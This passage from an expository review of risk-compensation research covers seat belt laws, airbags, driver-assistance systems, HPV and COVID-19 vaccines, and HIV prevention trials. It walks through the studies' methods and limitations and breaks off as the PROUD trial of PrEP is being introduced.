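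## Seat belt laws and driver assistance introduced at different times

American states passed their seat belt laws in different years, so researchers could compare states with and without a law in the same year, which Peltzman could not do. By the end of 1995, every state except New Hampshire had a seat belt law.

Suppose road deaths fall by 12% in a state that has just passed a law and by 5% in states that haven't. Safer cars, fuel prices and everything else that affected the whole country account for the 5%, so we can attribute only the remaining drop of about 7% to the law. One comparison like this could mislead, perhaps because the first state had a mild winter, but such coincidences tend to cancel out over dozens of states and many years. In practice, researchers fit an equation that adjusts for lasting differences between states, such as mountain roads, and for changes that affect every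 state in a given year.

The comparison would also mislead if states passed laws because their roads were becoming more dangerous. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, argue that the timing was mostly political. Opponents raised concerns about individual rights and about police using the laws to harass Black drivers, and a bill could wait for years if the governor cared more about gun control or the budget. Cohen and Einav also tested whether trends in road deaths predicted when a state would pass a law, and found no significant relationship.

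Researchers could also look for extra deaths among non-occupants, as Peltzman's critics did. Belts don't protect non-occupants, so extra deaths among them would be a sign of worse driving. This test is limited because pedestrian deaths also depend on how many people walk, and most states have so few that the number varies a lot by chance.

Wagenaar, Maybee and Sullivan (1988) studied the first eight states with seat belt laws. They compared front-seat deaths with deaths among non-occupants, among rear passengers and in neighbouring states. If belted drivers were killing more pedestrians, the comparison with non-occupants would make the laws look better than they were. The comparison with neighbouring states doesn't have that problem.

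In 1991 William Evans and John Graham published an analysis of seat belt laws that covered all 50 states from 1975 to 1987. (William Evans is not the Evans who wrote about traffic systems. Graham had worked on the earlier re-examinations of Peltzman's figures.) They found that the laws had reduced occupant deaths by about as much as engineers would have predicted. They also found weak evidence of more deaths among some non-occupants, though the increase seemed small compared with the number of lives saved. The oldest law in their data was three years old, and they warned that drivers might take several more years to finish adjusting.

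### Why dangerous roads have more belted drivers

Cohen and Einav had ten more years of data, covering the 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. They also had data on belt use, which most states collected by sending observers to randomly chosen junctions. The counts matter because the laws changed belt use by very different amounts. Hawaii's law raised it from 33% to 73%, while South Dakota's left it at 40%.

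But comparing belt use with deaths can mislead, because people are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous. A state with icy roads may have many belted drivers and many deaths, which makes belts appear to increase deaths. The same thing can happen within a state over time, if a year with many deaths frightens drivers into wearing belts or prompts officials to promote them.

Cohen and Einav dealt with this by using the laws as an "instrument", meaning something that changes belt use but has no other connection with deaths. They first estimated that the laws raised belt use by about 22 percentage points where police could stop a driver just for being unbelted ("primary enforcement"), and by 11 points where police could fine only drivers they had stopped for something else ("secondary enforcement"). They then related deaths only to the part of belt use that the laws predicted, so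 the calculation counts drivers who buckle up to avoid a fine but not those who do so because it is snowing.

The table shows how much the estimated effect depends on the method. Each figure is the change in yearly deaths nationwide for every extra percentage point of belt use. The 136 is Cohen and Einav's own figure, and the others are calculated from their estimates on the same scale.

| Method | Occupant deaths | Non-occupant deaths |
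|---|---|---|
| Adjust for the year and for measured differences, such as income | +68 | +29 |
| Also adjust for lasting differences between states | −71 | −3 (not significant) |
| Also use only the belt use that the laws predict | −136 | +18 (not significant) |

In the first row, seat belts appear to increase deaths among both drivers and pedestrians. Both results are statistically significant, so chance alone would be unlikely to produce them. Cohen and Einav think this probably misled some earlier researchers into accepting risk compensation. They include Risa, who studied Norway, and Garbacz, who saw little sign of an offset in 1985 but later found that belt use was associated with more deaths.

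The last step nearly doubles the estimated benefit to occupants. In a second version of the model, about half of that correction came from removing random errors in the belt counts, and the rest from accounting for people's tendency to buckle up when roads are dangerous.

The instrument is valid only if the laws affect deaths through belt use alone. If a state launched its law with a campaign that also promoted slower driving, the campaign could hide some risk compensation.

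### What a non-significant result leaves open

Cohen and Einav found no significant evidence of risk compensation, but this doesn't show that there was none. Their estimates imply that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would result in about 3,000 fewer occupant deaths a year and 400 more non-occupant deaths. The 95% range for non-occupants runs from about 400 fewer deaths to 1,200 more, and even at the upper end there would be a net saving of about 1,800 lives a year.

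A small rise in non-occupant deaths can also indicate a much larger offset, because the extra crashes kill car occupants too. In Cohen and Einav's data, an average of about 36,000 occupants and 7,000 non-occupants die each year. If 400 more non-occupants died because there were 6% more crashes, those crashes would also kill about 1,800 occupants. Belts would then have saved about 4,800 people if nobody had driven differently, and the 2,200 extra deaths would have cancelled 46% of that saving. But in the second version of the model, non-occupant deaths fall slightly, which would mean no offset. The data are consistent with both results, and under both, belts reduce total deaths.

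One result in the paper remained unexplained. When Cohen and Einav estimated the effect of the laws themselves instead of belt use, states that started with primary enforcement had about 9% more non-occupant deaths afterwards in one version of the model, but not in the other. They doubted that belts were responsible, because the result persisted when they adjusted for belt use. Only eight states started with primary enforcement, so something else that happened in a few of them could have caused the rise. Even if belts were to blame, those laws also cut occupant deaths by about 6%. With 36,000 occupant deaths and 7,000 non-occupant deaths, that would mean about 2,100 fewer occupant deaths and 600 more non-occupant deaths.

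### Why belts saved fewer lives than the government expected

Raising belt use to 90% would save an estimated 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year under the two versions of the model, compared with 5,536 in the federal estimate. A supporter of Peltzman might attribute the difference to worse driving.

That would require much worse driving. If belts alone would save 5,536 people and the actual saving among occupants was 3,000, crashes must have risen by about 8%. Only 22% of motorists would start wearing belts, so each of them would need to have about 38% more crashes. If the actual saving was 1,500, they would need to have 60% more. If the new wearers already had twice the average number of crashes, these increases fall to 19% and 30%. In Newfoundland, where 61% of drivers started wearing belts, Lund and Zador found no sign of riskier driving.

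Cohen and Einav's explanation is that the government measured belt use differently. Its formula used the rate among people in fatal crashes, whereas the 68% and 90% figures came from observing traffic. The riskiest drivers are the last to buckle up, so a rise of 22 percentage points in observed traffic means a smaller rise among the people most likely to be in a fatal crash.

The observers also worked mainly in daylight in the middle of the week, so their counts missed the lower belt use at night. Using laws as an instrument corrects for random errors in the counts but not for errors that always go in the same direction.

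The type of person who buckles up may also have changed over time. On average, the states' first laws raised belt use from 31% to 48%, and the people who complied early were probably fairly careful already. Raising use from 68% to 90% would reach drivers who are more dangerous and might save more lives per percentage point. Cohen and Einav looked for this pattern and didn't find it, although few states in their data had belt use near 90%.

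### The same test with 22 more years of data

Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, reproduced Cohen and Einav's results and extended the data to 2019. Another 21 states had moved to primary enforcement by then.

Anderson and colleagues also dealt with a problem that statisticians had only recently worked out. When states pass laws at different times, the usual method sometimes compares states that acted late with states that acted early. If New York's law is still saving more lives each year, a law that another state passes in 1992 will seem less effective than it is when compared with New York's. They therefore also used a newer method, in which the comparison states never had the type of law in question.

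Primary enforcement reduced occupant deaths by 5% to 9% with either method. Secondary enforcement had weaker effects that depended on the method. In most versions, neither type of law had a clear effect on non-occupants.

Anderson and colleagues also followed deaths year by year, which helps test the warning that drivers might adjust slowly. Before primary enforcement began, occupant deaths in states about to adopt it followed the same trend as elsewhere. Deaths in the adopting states then fell by about 5% in the first year and were almost 9% lower after four or more years. If drivers had gradually learned to take more risks, the benefit should have shrunk.

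The laws look worst in analyses that weight states by population, which gives California much more influence than Wyoming. In the data up to 1997, moving from secondary to primary enforcement was associated with about 14% more non-occupant deaths and only 1% fewer occupant deaths. Taken literally, this means the change added more deaths than it prevented. But only five states and the District of Columbia had made that change by then, three of the six in the last three months of 1997, and the result depends heavily on California, Georgia and Louisiana. With data up to 2019, the same method shows a clear fall in occupant deaths and no significant rise in non-occupant deaths, although the newer method still shows a rise of about 9% in the latter.

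Houston and Richardson (2007), in *Risk Compensation or Risk Reduction*, found the opposite of risk compensation in state data from 1985 to 2002. Both occupants and non-occupants were safer in states with belt laws and higher belt use. It isn't obvious why belts would make drivers more careful, though Evans has suggested that fastening one reminds people that they could crash.

### Early airbags and antilock brakes

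Drivers bought the first airbags and antilock brakes voluntarily, so researchers could not use the timing of a law to measure their effects. In *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (2006), Winston, Maheshri and Mannering followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996. Of these, 271 switched to a car with an airbag and 270 to one with antilock brakes.

Safety-conscious drivers were more likely to buy both devices. After adjusting for this, Winston and colleagues found that neither device had a significant effect on collisions or injuries. They inferred that drivers had offset the added safety by driving more aggressively, which would mean an offset share of about 1.

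This inference goes well beyond the data. Winston and colleagues had no data on how anyone drove, and their original sample contained only 16 accidents with an evident injury or worse. Their best estimate was that airbags made such an accident about 20% less likely, with a standard error of 25 percentage points, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 69% fall to a 29% rise. They quoted federal engineers who had expected airbags to reduce injuries by 20%, which matches this estimate, and deaths by up to 40%. They compared their estimate with the 40% figure for deaths instead and concluded that there was considerable offset, though they admitted in the same footnote that the estimate was very imprecise.

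The collision data don't support their explanation either. Airbags don't prevent collisions, so drivers who became more aggressive after getting an airbag should have had more collisions. The estimate was a decrease, although it wasn't statistically significant.

Insurance claims for injuries rose after cars gained driver's airbags, and drivers of those cars were more likely to be at fault in fatal crashes with other vehicles, suggesting that airbags might have made people drive less carefully. But Harless and Hoffer (2003), in *Testing for offsetting behavior and adverse recruitment among drivers of airbag-equipped vehicles*, pointed out that dangerous drivers might have been choosing cars with airbags. Winston and colleagues found the opposite in Washington, where safer drivers tended to choose cars with airbags. Without knowing who bought the cars, nobody can tell from the claims whether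 airbags changed how people drove.

### Driver assistance in Texas

Twenty years later, two of the same researchers published a much better test, *AI at the Wheel* (Maheshri, Winston and Wu, 2026). It studied driver-assistance systems, such as automatic emergency braking, lane-departure warnings and adaptive cruise control, using records of every vehicle registered in Texas from 2010 to 2018 and every accident reported to the police there. The records include cars that never crashed, so the study avoids the main fault that Maheshri and Winston find in other road-safety research.

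Manufacturers added these systems to different versions of the same car at different times. The most expensive version of the Acura MDX, a large family car, got one in the 2015 model year and the middle version got one in 2018, while the cheapest version never had one during the study. Researchers can therefore compare accidents in, say, 2016 between the expensive 2015 and 2014 cars, and then make the same comparison for the cheapest version. If the newer expensive cars had 15% fewer accidents than the older ones, and the newer cheap cars had 4% fewer, researchers would attribute a fall of about 11% to the system.

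| Type of accident | Estimated effect of driver assistance |
|---|---|
| All accidents involving one vehicle | −14% |
| All accidents involving several vehicles | −11% |
| Fatal accidents involving one vehicle | −32% |
| Fatal accidents involving several vehicles | −1% (95% range: −22% to +28%) |

These figures already include any extra crashes from changes in driving, such as people with automatic braking texting more at the wheel. The offset share for accidents as a whole must therefore be below 1. This is notable because the same researchers had earlier argued that drivers cancelled out the benefits of airbags. They can't say how large the offset was, because they didn't measure what the systems would have achieved if nobody had driven differently. Yang and colleagues' sensor data suggest that the offset was small for the most urgent warnings.

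The result for fatal crashes between vehicles is much less certain. Maheshri and colleagues suggest that a car with these systems can avoid hitting others but do little to stop another car from hitting it. That is plausible, but the uncertainty range also includes a 28% rise in these crashes. Nearly half of the fatal accidents in their data involved one vehicle, so a rise of that size would cancel almost all of the reduction in single-vehicle accidents. On the best estimates, the systems reduce fatal accidents by about 16% overall. The results also don't separate out pedestrians and cyclists, who are the most exposed if drivers pay less attention.

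Maheshri and colleagues checked several other explanations. They estimated that owners drove slightly more after the systems arrived, and they could rule out a fall of more than 4%. Buyers of the newly equipped versions differed from earlier buyers by less than 5% on nearly every measured characteristic, such as age and income. Before getting driver assistance, early adopters had crash rates similar to those of later adopters.

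Other problems are harder to exclude. The records show which versions offered a system, but if it was optional, they don't show which buyers paid for it. If a manufacturer introduced driver assistance and better headlights on the same version in the same year, the estimated effect of driver assistance would include the effect of the headlights.

A simple before-and-after comparison would have been misleading, because road deaths in Texas rose by 19.5% over the period as driver assistance spread. Maheshri and colleagues attribute this mostly to people driving about 20% more miles, and estimate that driver assistance alone would have reduced deaths by 1.9%. The effect was small because about 85% of registered vehicles still didn't have it at the end of the period.

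### How large offsets usually are

Specialists have interpreted the research on road safety very differently. Winston and colleagues wrote in 2006 that most tests of car-safety policies had found some offset. They also cited two safety researchers, O'Neill and Williams, who claimed that studies had repeatedly refuted the idea. Cohen and Einav called the results for non-occupants mixed. Specialists disagree partly about what counts as support for the theory, since a study may find only a small offset.

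The comparisons in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* are more useful. Evans thought the evidence was usually too uncertain for an exact figure, so he placed each measure in a broad range. Some of his examples, with his ranges converted to offset shares, are:

| Change | What happened | Offset share |
|---|---|---|
| Protective beams inside car doors | Most drivers don't know about them, so they have no reason to drive differently | Close to 0 |
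| Studded tyres in Sweden | Drivers took a bend faster but were still less likely to skid | Between 0 and 1 |
| Compulsory vehicle inspections | Researchers found no clear effect on safety | About 1 |
| A green light that flashes before it turns yellow, in Israel | Crashes increased | Above 1 |

An offset share of about 1 doesn't always mean that people took more risks. Inspections may simply do little to prevent crashes.

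People also respond when the roads seem more dangerous. Sweden and Iceland expected more accidents when they switched from driving on the left to driving on the right, but deaths fell substantially. Small cars are another example. A driver in a collision between two small cars was 2.35 times as likely to die or be seriously hurt as one in a collision between two large cars. But collisions between small cars were so much less frequent that they caused 30% fewer deaths and injuries per car on the road, after adjusting for drivers' ages.

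Evans's examples can't be used to estimate an average offset share, because he collected whatever researchers had happened to study and publish. But his clearest reversals, the flashing green light and the painted crossings described earlier, don't physically protect anybody, so a slightly less careful driver or pedestrian may be enough to cancel their benefit.

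## Whether vaccinated people take more risks

A vaccine, like a seat belt, may make the people it protects less careful. Critics of the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), a sexually transmitted virus that can cause cancer, fear that vaccinated girls will have sex earlier, with more partners or without condoms. A similar worry is that people vaccinated against COVID-19 will stop wearing masks, washing their hands and keeping their distance.

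### Who objected to the HPV vaccine

US regulators licensed the first HPV vaccine in 2006. It works poorly in people who have already been exposed to the virus, so health services try to give it before children become sexually active, often at 11 or 12. This timing made some parents and religious leaders uneasy. *Tempest in a teapot* (Kasting, Shapiro and colleagues, 2016) quotes several Roman Catholic bishops in Canada, who said that vaccination in schools "sends a message that early sexual intercourse is allowed". *The association of human papillomavirus vaccination with sexual behaviours* describes similar fears among parents and other groups in Britain after vaccination began there in 2008. In several surveys, 16–26% of parents worried that the vaccine would make their child take more sexual risks, though only 3–6% gave this as a reason for refusing it.

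The bishops' objection differs slightly from risk compensation, because a girl could feel no safer after the vaccine and still take it as permission to have sex. Brewer (2007) criticised earlier studies for not testing whether feeling safer was what changed people's behaviour, but had found in other work that people vaccinated against Lyme disease felt less at risk than unvaccinated people.

Kasting and colleagues summarise a study by Mayhew and colleagues of 339 girls and women aged 13 to 21 who had been vaccinated against HPV. Overall, the risk participants thought they faced from other sexually transmitted infections didn't predict their sexual behaviour over the next six months. Among those aged 16 to 21 who had never had sex, those who wrongly thought the vaccine had lowered that risk were less likely to start having sex.

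### What it would take to cancel the protection

Two types of HPV cause about 70% of cervical cancers. Suppose a vaccine blocks both completely and does nothing against the other types. If risk rises in proportion to exposure, a vaccinated girl's exposure to HPV would have to be about 3.3 times as high to bring her cancer risk back to where it was. The increase needed is probably larger, because most sexually active people catch HPV anyway, so each extra partner adds less to the risk.

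But the vaccine doesn't protect against pregnancy, chlamydia or HIV, so it wouldn't offset any increase in them caused by riskier behavior. Such increases are harmful externalities in Bavli's terms, and they matter for the same reason as pedestrian deaths in the seat belt dispute. If they occurred, critics could have a legitimate complaint even if the vaccine greatly reduced cancer.

A vaccine against HIV would be a closer test, because condoms and the vaccine would protect against the same disease. *The Potential Impact of Preventive HIV Vaccines in China* models a hypothetical vaccine that prevents 23% of new infections over a decade. In the worst case, labeled "100% risk compensation", the vaccine still prevents 18%. Despite the name, riskier behavior in that case offsets only about 22% of the vaccine's benefit.

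### What women report about themselves

Surveys can't easily show whether vaccination or sexual activity came first. In a Swedish survey that Kasting and colleagues include, 41% of vaccinated young women had had a one-night stand, compared with 29% of unvaccinated ones. But 62% of the sample had started having sex before they were vaccinated. Some women seek the vaccine because they are sexually active, and doctors are more likely to recommend it to sexually active women.

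In *Human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccination and subsequent sexual behaviour*, Hansen, Kjær and colleagues (2014) surveyed randomly selected women aged 18 to 46 in Denmark, Norway and Sweden, of whom 3,805 said they had had the vaccine and 40,247 said they hadn't. To focus on behaviour after vaccination, they asked about ages and identified 1,539 women who had the vaccine before they first had sex or at the same age. These women didn't start having sex younger than unvaccinated women or have more partners, and they were more likely to have used contraception the first time.

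Among women vaccinated through an organised programme, the odds of having used no contraception the first time they had sex were 73% lower than among unvaccinated women. The vaccine is unlikely to have caused this difference. More probably, careful people are more likely to get vaccinated. If so, vaccinated women could have become somewhat less careful after vaccination and still have compared well with unvaccinated women.

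Most of this research covers only women. *HPV vaccination has not increased sexual activity or accelerated sexual debut* (Brouwer, Delinger and colleagues, 2019) included men, but its sample was just 241 people aged 18 to 22 in and around Ann Arbor, Michigan. Vaccinated participants had about 19% fewer partners per year, after adjusting for how long people had been sexually active and for other differences. But at any given age, vaccinated people who hadn't yet had sex were an estimated 27% more likely to start, with a 95% range from 14% less likely to 87% more likely. (The abstract swaps these two results.) That range is too wide to support the title's claim about sexual debut.

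Critics can point to a Dutch study, *Changes in (risk) behavior and HPV knowledge among Dutch girls*, which sent questionnaires to girls aged 16 and 17 every six months for two years. Vaccinated girls had 19% higher odds of being sexually active, and the gap widened slightly over time, as would be expected if vaccination led girls to take more risks. They were also less likely to use condoms with a steady partner. However, they had slightly fewer partners and were much more likely to use contraceptives, so some may have switched from condoms to the pill. The vaccinated girls also drank more and were more likely to live in cities, so the gap might have widened even without the vaccine. Only 2,989 of the 19,939 girls invited took part, and about half of those had dropped out by the last round.

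Other results are just as mixed. *Cervical cancer risk perceptions, sexual risk behaviors and sexually transmitted infections*, a follow-up study from Uganda, cites some earlier research in the US and England which found that vaccinated young people took fewer precautions, though not more risks, and other studies that linked vaccination to safer behaviour. *Adolescence sexually transmitted infections and human papillomavirus vaccination* (2026), a survey of 866 Danish pupils, found that vaccinated pupils used condoms more, although the same team had earlier found that vaccinated pupils were more likely to stop using them.

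Comparing whole populations before and after a programme starts avoids the problem of who chooses vaccination. The Danish paper describes a study that did this with 298,265 girls in British Columbia. After the province began vaccinating in schools, the odds that a girl had ever had sex were 21% lower, and the odds that she had done so before 14 were 24% lower. The vaccine probably didn't cause these declines, and teenagers' behaviour may have been changing anyway, so this comparison has the same weakness as Peltzman's.

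### Pregnancies and infections in medical records

People may lie or forget when they answer questions about sex, so some researchers turned to medical records. In *Sexual Activity–Related Outcomes After Human Papillomavirus Vaccination of 11- to 12-Year-Olds* (2012), Bednarczyk, Davis and colleagues followed 1,398 American girls, 493 of them vaccinated against HPV, for up to three years. They counted pregnancies, sexually transmitted infections, tests for either, and advice about contraception. These events were 29% more common among the vaccinated girls, with a 95% confidence interval from 8% less common to 80% more common.

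That result can't rule out a considerable increase. But a girl who asks a doctor about contraception is being careful, and such requests were about twice as common among the vaccinated girls, although that difference wasn't statistically significant either. Diagnoses of pregnancy and of chlamydia each differed between the two groups by less than one case per 1,000 girls per year.

A later study, *Incidence of sexually transmitted infections after human papillomavirus vaccination among adolescent females* (Jena and colleagues, 2015), had far more girls and a better comparison. It used insurance claims for American girls aged 12 to 18 to compare infection rates before and after vaccination, and made the same comparison over matching periods for unvaccinated girls of the same age.

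| | Girls with an infection per 1,000, year before | Year after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccinated (21,610 girls) | 4.3 | 6.8 | 56% |
| Unvaccinated (186,501 girls) | 2.8 | 4.2 | 50% |

In the year before vaccination, when the vaccine could not have been responsible, infections were already about 55% more common among the girls who went on to be vaccinated than among the others. They were 62% more common in the year after, and a researcher who looked only at that year might well have blamed the vaccine. After adjustment, the odds of an infection rose 5% more among vaccinated girls than among the others, with a 95% confidence interval from 20% less to 38% more.

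This comparison assumes that without the vaccine, infections would have risen by the same percentage in both groups. If they would instead have risen by the same number per 1,000 girls, the vaccine could account for about one extra infection per 1,000, though a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. The percentage assumption seems more sensible, since a group that starts out more sexually active will probably see a larger rise as its members get older.

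The most convincing study of behaviour compares girls who were eligible for Ontario's vaccination programme with girls in earlier school years who weren't. Girls don't choose their year of birth, so neither careful girls nor sexually active ones could have been overrepresented in the eligible group. According to Kasting and colleagues, Smith and colleagues used health records to follow 128,712 eligible girls and 131,781 ineligible ones from the age of about 13 to the end of school. Vaccination made almost no difference to the odds of a pregnancy or infection (2% lower, with a 95% range from 16% lower to 14% higher).

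### How good the evidence on behaviour is

The evidence is less overwhelming than reviews published at about this time make it seem. Kasting and colleagues reviewed 20 studies with 521,879 participants and concluded that none had found riskier behaviour or more infections after vaccination. About 90% of those participants come from the insurance and Ontario studies. Most of the other studies are small surveys carried out at a single point in time. The reviewers gave the 20 studies an average quality score of 6.2 out of 10, with the lowest at 1.8. Another systematic review, of 21 studies, reached a similar conclusion but rated all except one as weak or moderate in quality.

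*Tempest in a teapot* also lists ties to Merck, which makes an HPV vaccine, for three of its five authors. That is a reason to check the underlying studies rather than rely on the paper's summary of them. The Ontario result is well supported without that summary.

The medical research network Cochrane has since published a much larger review, *Effects of human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccination programmes on community rates* (Henschke, Bergman and colleagues, 2025), but it adds little on this point. The reviewers judged with moderate certainty that the vaccine doesn't increase sexual activity, based on six studies that measured rates of sexually transmitted infections. The largest had 260,493 participants, exactly the number in the Ontario study, so it is probably the same evidence.

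### Why the fall in cancer matters more

The Cochrane review does add evidence on disease. Cervical cancer usually takes more than ten years to develop after infection, so earlier reviewers had little evidence on it. Henschke and colleagues found 225 studies covering more than 132 million people. Among women vaccinated at 16 or younger, cervical cancer was 80% less common than among unvaccinated women (95% range: 56–91%), and severe precancerous changes were 74% less common in the long term. Among women vaccinated at any age, cervical cancer was 63% less common. The Vaccine Integrity Project's *HPV Vaccine*, which adds studies published up to January 2026, gives 65%.

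Like the Texas accident figures for driver assistance, these figures already include the effects of any change in behaviour. Suppose the vaccine would have cut cancer by 90% if nobody had behaved differently, but vaccinated women took more risks, which doubled the remaining 10%. Researchers would observe a fall of 80%. They couldn't tell that the offset share was 11%, but they would know it was far below 100%. So we can be confident that the vaccine prevents more cervical cancer than it causes through riskier sex, even though most of the studies of sexual behaviour are poor.

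This does require the fall to be real, and most of these studies didn't randomly assign the vaccine. Henschke and colleagues rated their risk of bias as moderate at best and critical at worst. If vaccinated women were already at lower risk, the vaccine would look better than it is. In *Effectiveness of human papillomavirus vaccine against cervical precancer in Japan*, for example, 14.3% of unvaccinated women had had ten or more partners, compared with 7.4% of vaccinated women, partly because the unvaccinated women were older. But even if every case of cancer occurred among women with that many partners, this difference would only halve the rate, not reduce it by 80%.

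All nine studies that compared whole populations before and after vaccination began also found that cervical cancer became less common. These populations include both careful and careless people, so differences between the two groups can't explain the fall, although better screening might explain some of it.

According to Cochrane's *What are the benefits and risks of different human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccines*, vaccination appears to increase attendance at cervical screening, even though vaccinated women might be tempted to skip it. They would have better reason to skip screening than to stop using condoms, since the vaccine and screening both aim to prevent cervical cancer.

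None of this rules out a small rise in other infections. At the top of the insurance study's range, the vaccine would account for about 2 of the 6.8 infections per 1,000 girls in the year after vaccination. Brouwer and colleagues cite an official estimate that vaccinating 80% of American adolescents would prevent another 53,000 cases of cervical cancer. If both figures are right, it would be hard to show that the vaccine does net harm to health, though someone could still object to it on moral grounds.

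### COVID-19 vaccines and other people's risk

COVID-19 spreads through ordinary contact, so a vaccinated person who becomes less careful can endanger many more people. The table shows an imaginary vaccine that cuts the chance of catching the disease from a given contact by 30% and the chance of dying as a result of that contact by 90%.

| Vaccinated person's contacts | Their own risk of death | Their risk of catching the disease |
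|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | −90% | −30% |
| 43% more | −86% | no change |
| Twice as many | −80% | +40% |

In the last row, the vaccinated person is much safer than before but more likely to catch the disease and pass it on. This puts frail or unvaccinated people at greater risk, as pedestrians would be if drivers wearing seat belts drove less carefully. Whether total deaths go up depends on whom the vaccinated person meets and on whether the vaccine also makes an infected person less contagious. If a vaccine cut infections by 90%, contacts would have to rise tenfold before vaccinated people became more likely to catch the disease.

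Sorrentino, Fiorilla and colleagues (2025), in *Does COVID-19 vaccination affect risk perception and adherence to preventive behaviors?*, reviewed ten studies of how people behaved and judged that, overall, vaccinated and unvaccinated people kept up precautions to a similar degree. The largest study covered 221,791 people in Belgium between July 2020 and March 2022, and another recorded the social contacts of 29,292 adults in 16 European countries. In some of the studies, 62–78% of vaccinated people went on wearing masks consistently, but we can learn little from this without knowing how many did so before vaccination.

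One study did find signs of compensation among its participants, all of whom were vaccinated. Their handwashing fell by 15% and distancing by 22%, while their use of public transport rose by 18%. But Egyptian medical students who had received a booster were more careful than those who hadn't. A survey of 191 South Korean mothers found no difference by vaccination status, but only 31 were unvaccinated, so it could have missed a fairly large difference.

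### Changing rules and cautious people

These findings are hard to interpret because vaccines arrived while governments were changing the rules, and cautious people were often the keenest to get vaccinated. The two problems distort the results in opposite directions. Suppose that as shops and offices reopen, newly vaccinated people go from 4 contacts a day to 8, and unvaccinated people go from 6 to 9. Looking only at the increase among vaccinated people could overstate the effect of vaccination, because reopening also increased contacts. Comparing the two groups only after reopening could hide an effect, because the vaccinated group started with fewer contacts.

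A researcher who followed only the vaccinated group would see contacts double and might attribute all 4 extra contacts to the vaccine. Another who surveyed both groups only after the reopening would find that vaccinated people still had fewer contacts, and might conclude that there was no risk compensation. If we compare how much contacts changed in each group, the vaccine accounts for about 1 of the 4 extra contacts. The first mistake could explain why one study found less distancing among vaccinated people, and the second could explain why another found more caution among boosted students.

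Comparing changes in behaviour between vaccinated and unvaccinated people in the same country would miss responses to vaccination that affect everybody. Unvaccinated people may also relax once most of those around them are protected, and governments lifted restrictions partly because vaccines had made it safer to do so. These responses aren't necessarily a failure of the policy. Like Peltzman's drivers, people were trading some of their added safety for something they valued, and getting back to normal life was a large part of the policy's purpose.

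Sorrentino and colleagues also combined six of the studies, with 9,115 participants, to compare how much risk people thought they faced. On a scale of 0 to 100, vaccinated people averaged 70.3 and unvaccinated people 70.8. This is weak evidence against compensation. Each average is uncertain by about 9 points either way. Vaccinated people may also have started out more worried, and the comparison would miss a drop from, for example, 80 to 70 after vaccination. Some surveys in the review also asked whether COVID-19 seriously threatened public health, which people could believe while feeling safe themselves.

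## Randomised trials of protective treatments

People who choose protection tend to differ from those who don't, which weakened many of the studies of belts and vaccines. A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning protection at random. With enough participants, each group contains about the same mix of careful and reckless people, so a later difference in deaths or infections comes either from the protection or from luck.

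Like the cancer figures for the HPV vaccine, a trial's count of deaths or infections includes the results of any riskier behaviour, so it measures the direct effect and the offset together, but only if participants know that they are protected. In a blinded trial, nobody knows who got the treatment and who got a placebo (a dummy version). Both groups then have the same reason to be careful or careless, so risk compensation doesn't affect the comparison. *The Context of Sexual Risk Behaviour* makes this point about the early trials of drugs to prevent HIV. In an open-label trial, everyone knows what they are getting, so the results include any risk compensation.

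Running both kinds of trial could show how large the offset is. Suppose 100 people in each untreated group catch a disease. In the blinded trial, 40 treated people catch it, and in the open-label trial, 55 do. The treatment prevents 60 cases if behaviour stays the same but only 45 when people know they are being treated, so the offset share is 25%. Real comparisons are harder to interpret, partly because people may take a pill more reliably when they know it isn't a placebo.

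### Circumcision and HIV

Between 2002 and 2006, investigators in South Africa, Kenya and Uganda randomly assigned 10,908 men to be circumcised immediately or later. The men obviously knew which group they were in. *Impact of male circumcision on risk of HIV infection in men* gives the results:

| Trial | HIV infections, circumcised group | HIV infections, uncircumcised group | Ratio of infection rates (95% range) |
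|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 20 | 49 | 0.40 (0.24–0.68) |
| Kenya | 22 | 47 | 0.41 (0.24–0.70) |
| Uganda | 22 | 45 | 0.43 (0.24–0.75) |
| Combined | 64 | 141 | 0.41 (0.30–0.56) |

In three randomised trials, circumcision cut men's HIV infections by about 59%, a figure that includes the effect of any change in their behaviour during the trials. Investigators stopped all three trials early, which tends to exaggerate a benefit, but luck is unlikely to have produced nearly the same result three times.

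Kalichman, Eaton and Pinkerton (2007), in *Circumcision for HIV Prevention*, warned that men might behave differently outside a trial. They thought many would seek circumcision because they disliked condoms or wanted more partners. They also noted that 73% of South African men aged 15 to 24 said they had used a condom the last time they had sex, so condom use could fall a lot.

A rough calculation shows how much that could matter. Suppose 73% of men always use condoms, the rest never do, and condoms cut the risk of infection by 80%. If circumcision cuts the remaining risk by 59% and a quarter of the condom users then stop using them, the offset share is about 24%. If all of them stop, it is about 98%, and the men's average risk barely falls. A man who swaps condoms for circumcision roughly doubles his risk.

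The evidence suggests that few men took more sexual risks after circumcision. *Risk Compensation Is Not Associated with Male Circumcision in Kisumu, Kenya* (Mattson, Campbell and colleagues, 2008) compared detailed sexual histories from men in the Kenyan trial at the start and after 6 and 12 months, and found no sign that circumcised men took more risks than the others. But the investigators didn't yet know whether circumcision protected against HIV, so these men had less reason to take more risks than men circumcised later.

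Later studies therefore matter more. *Learning That Circumcision Is Protective against HIV* reports that studies of medically circumcised men found little or no risk compensation. It also mentions African surveys in which circumcised men were no less likely to have HIV. Risk compensation could explain that, but so could traditional circumcisions that leave part of the foreskin. *Voluntary medical male circumcision (VMMC) for prevention of heterosexual transmission of HIV* cites a 2013 Ugandan study in which circumcised men behaved more riskily, though the study had not assigned them to be circumcised.

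After the trials, the World Health Organization (WHO) and the United Nations AIDS programme recommended circumcision in countries where HIV was common and few men were circumcised. By 2016, surgeons had performed nearly 15 million circumcisions in 14 African countries.

### PROUD and the HIV prevention pill

The best test of risk compensation is the PROUD trial of pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP), a daily pill that prevents HIV. Placebo-controlled trials had already shown that PrEP worked but, as *Electronic health records to capture primary outcome measures* explains, some feared that people who knew they were taking it would take more risks and cancel out the protection.

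*Pre-exposure prophylaxis to prevent the acquisition of HIV-1 infection (PROUD)* describes an open-label trial designed to find out whether people taking a daily pill to prevent HIV would take more sexual risks and so offset its benefit. Clinics in England enrolled 544 participants, almost all of them gay or bisexual men, who had recently had anal sex without a condom. The investigators randomly assigned 275 to start the pill immediately and 269 to wait a year.

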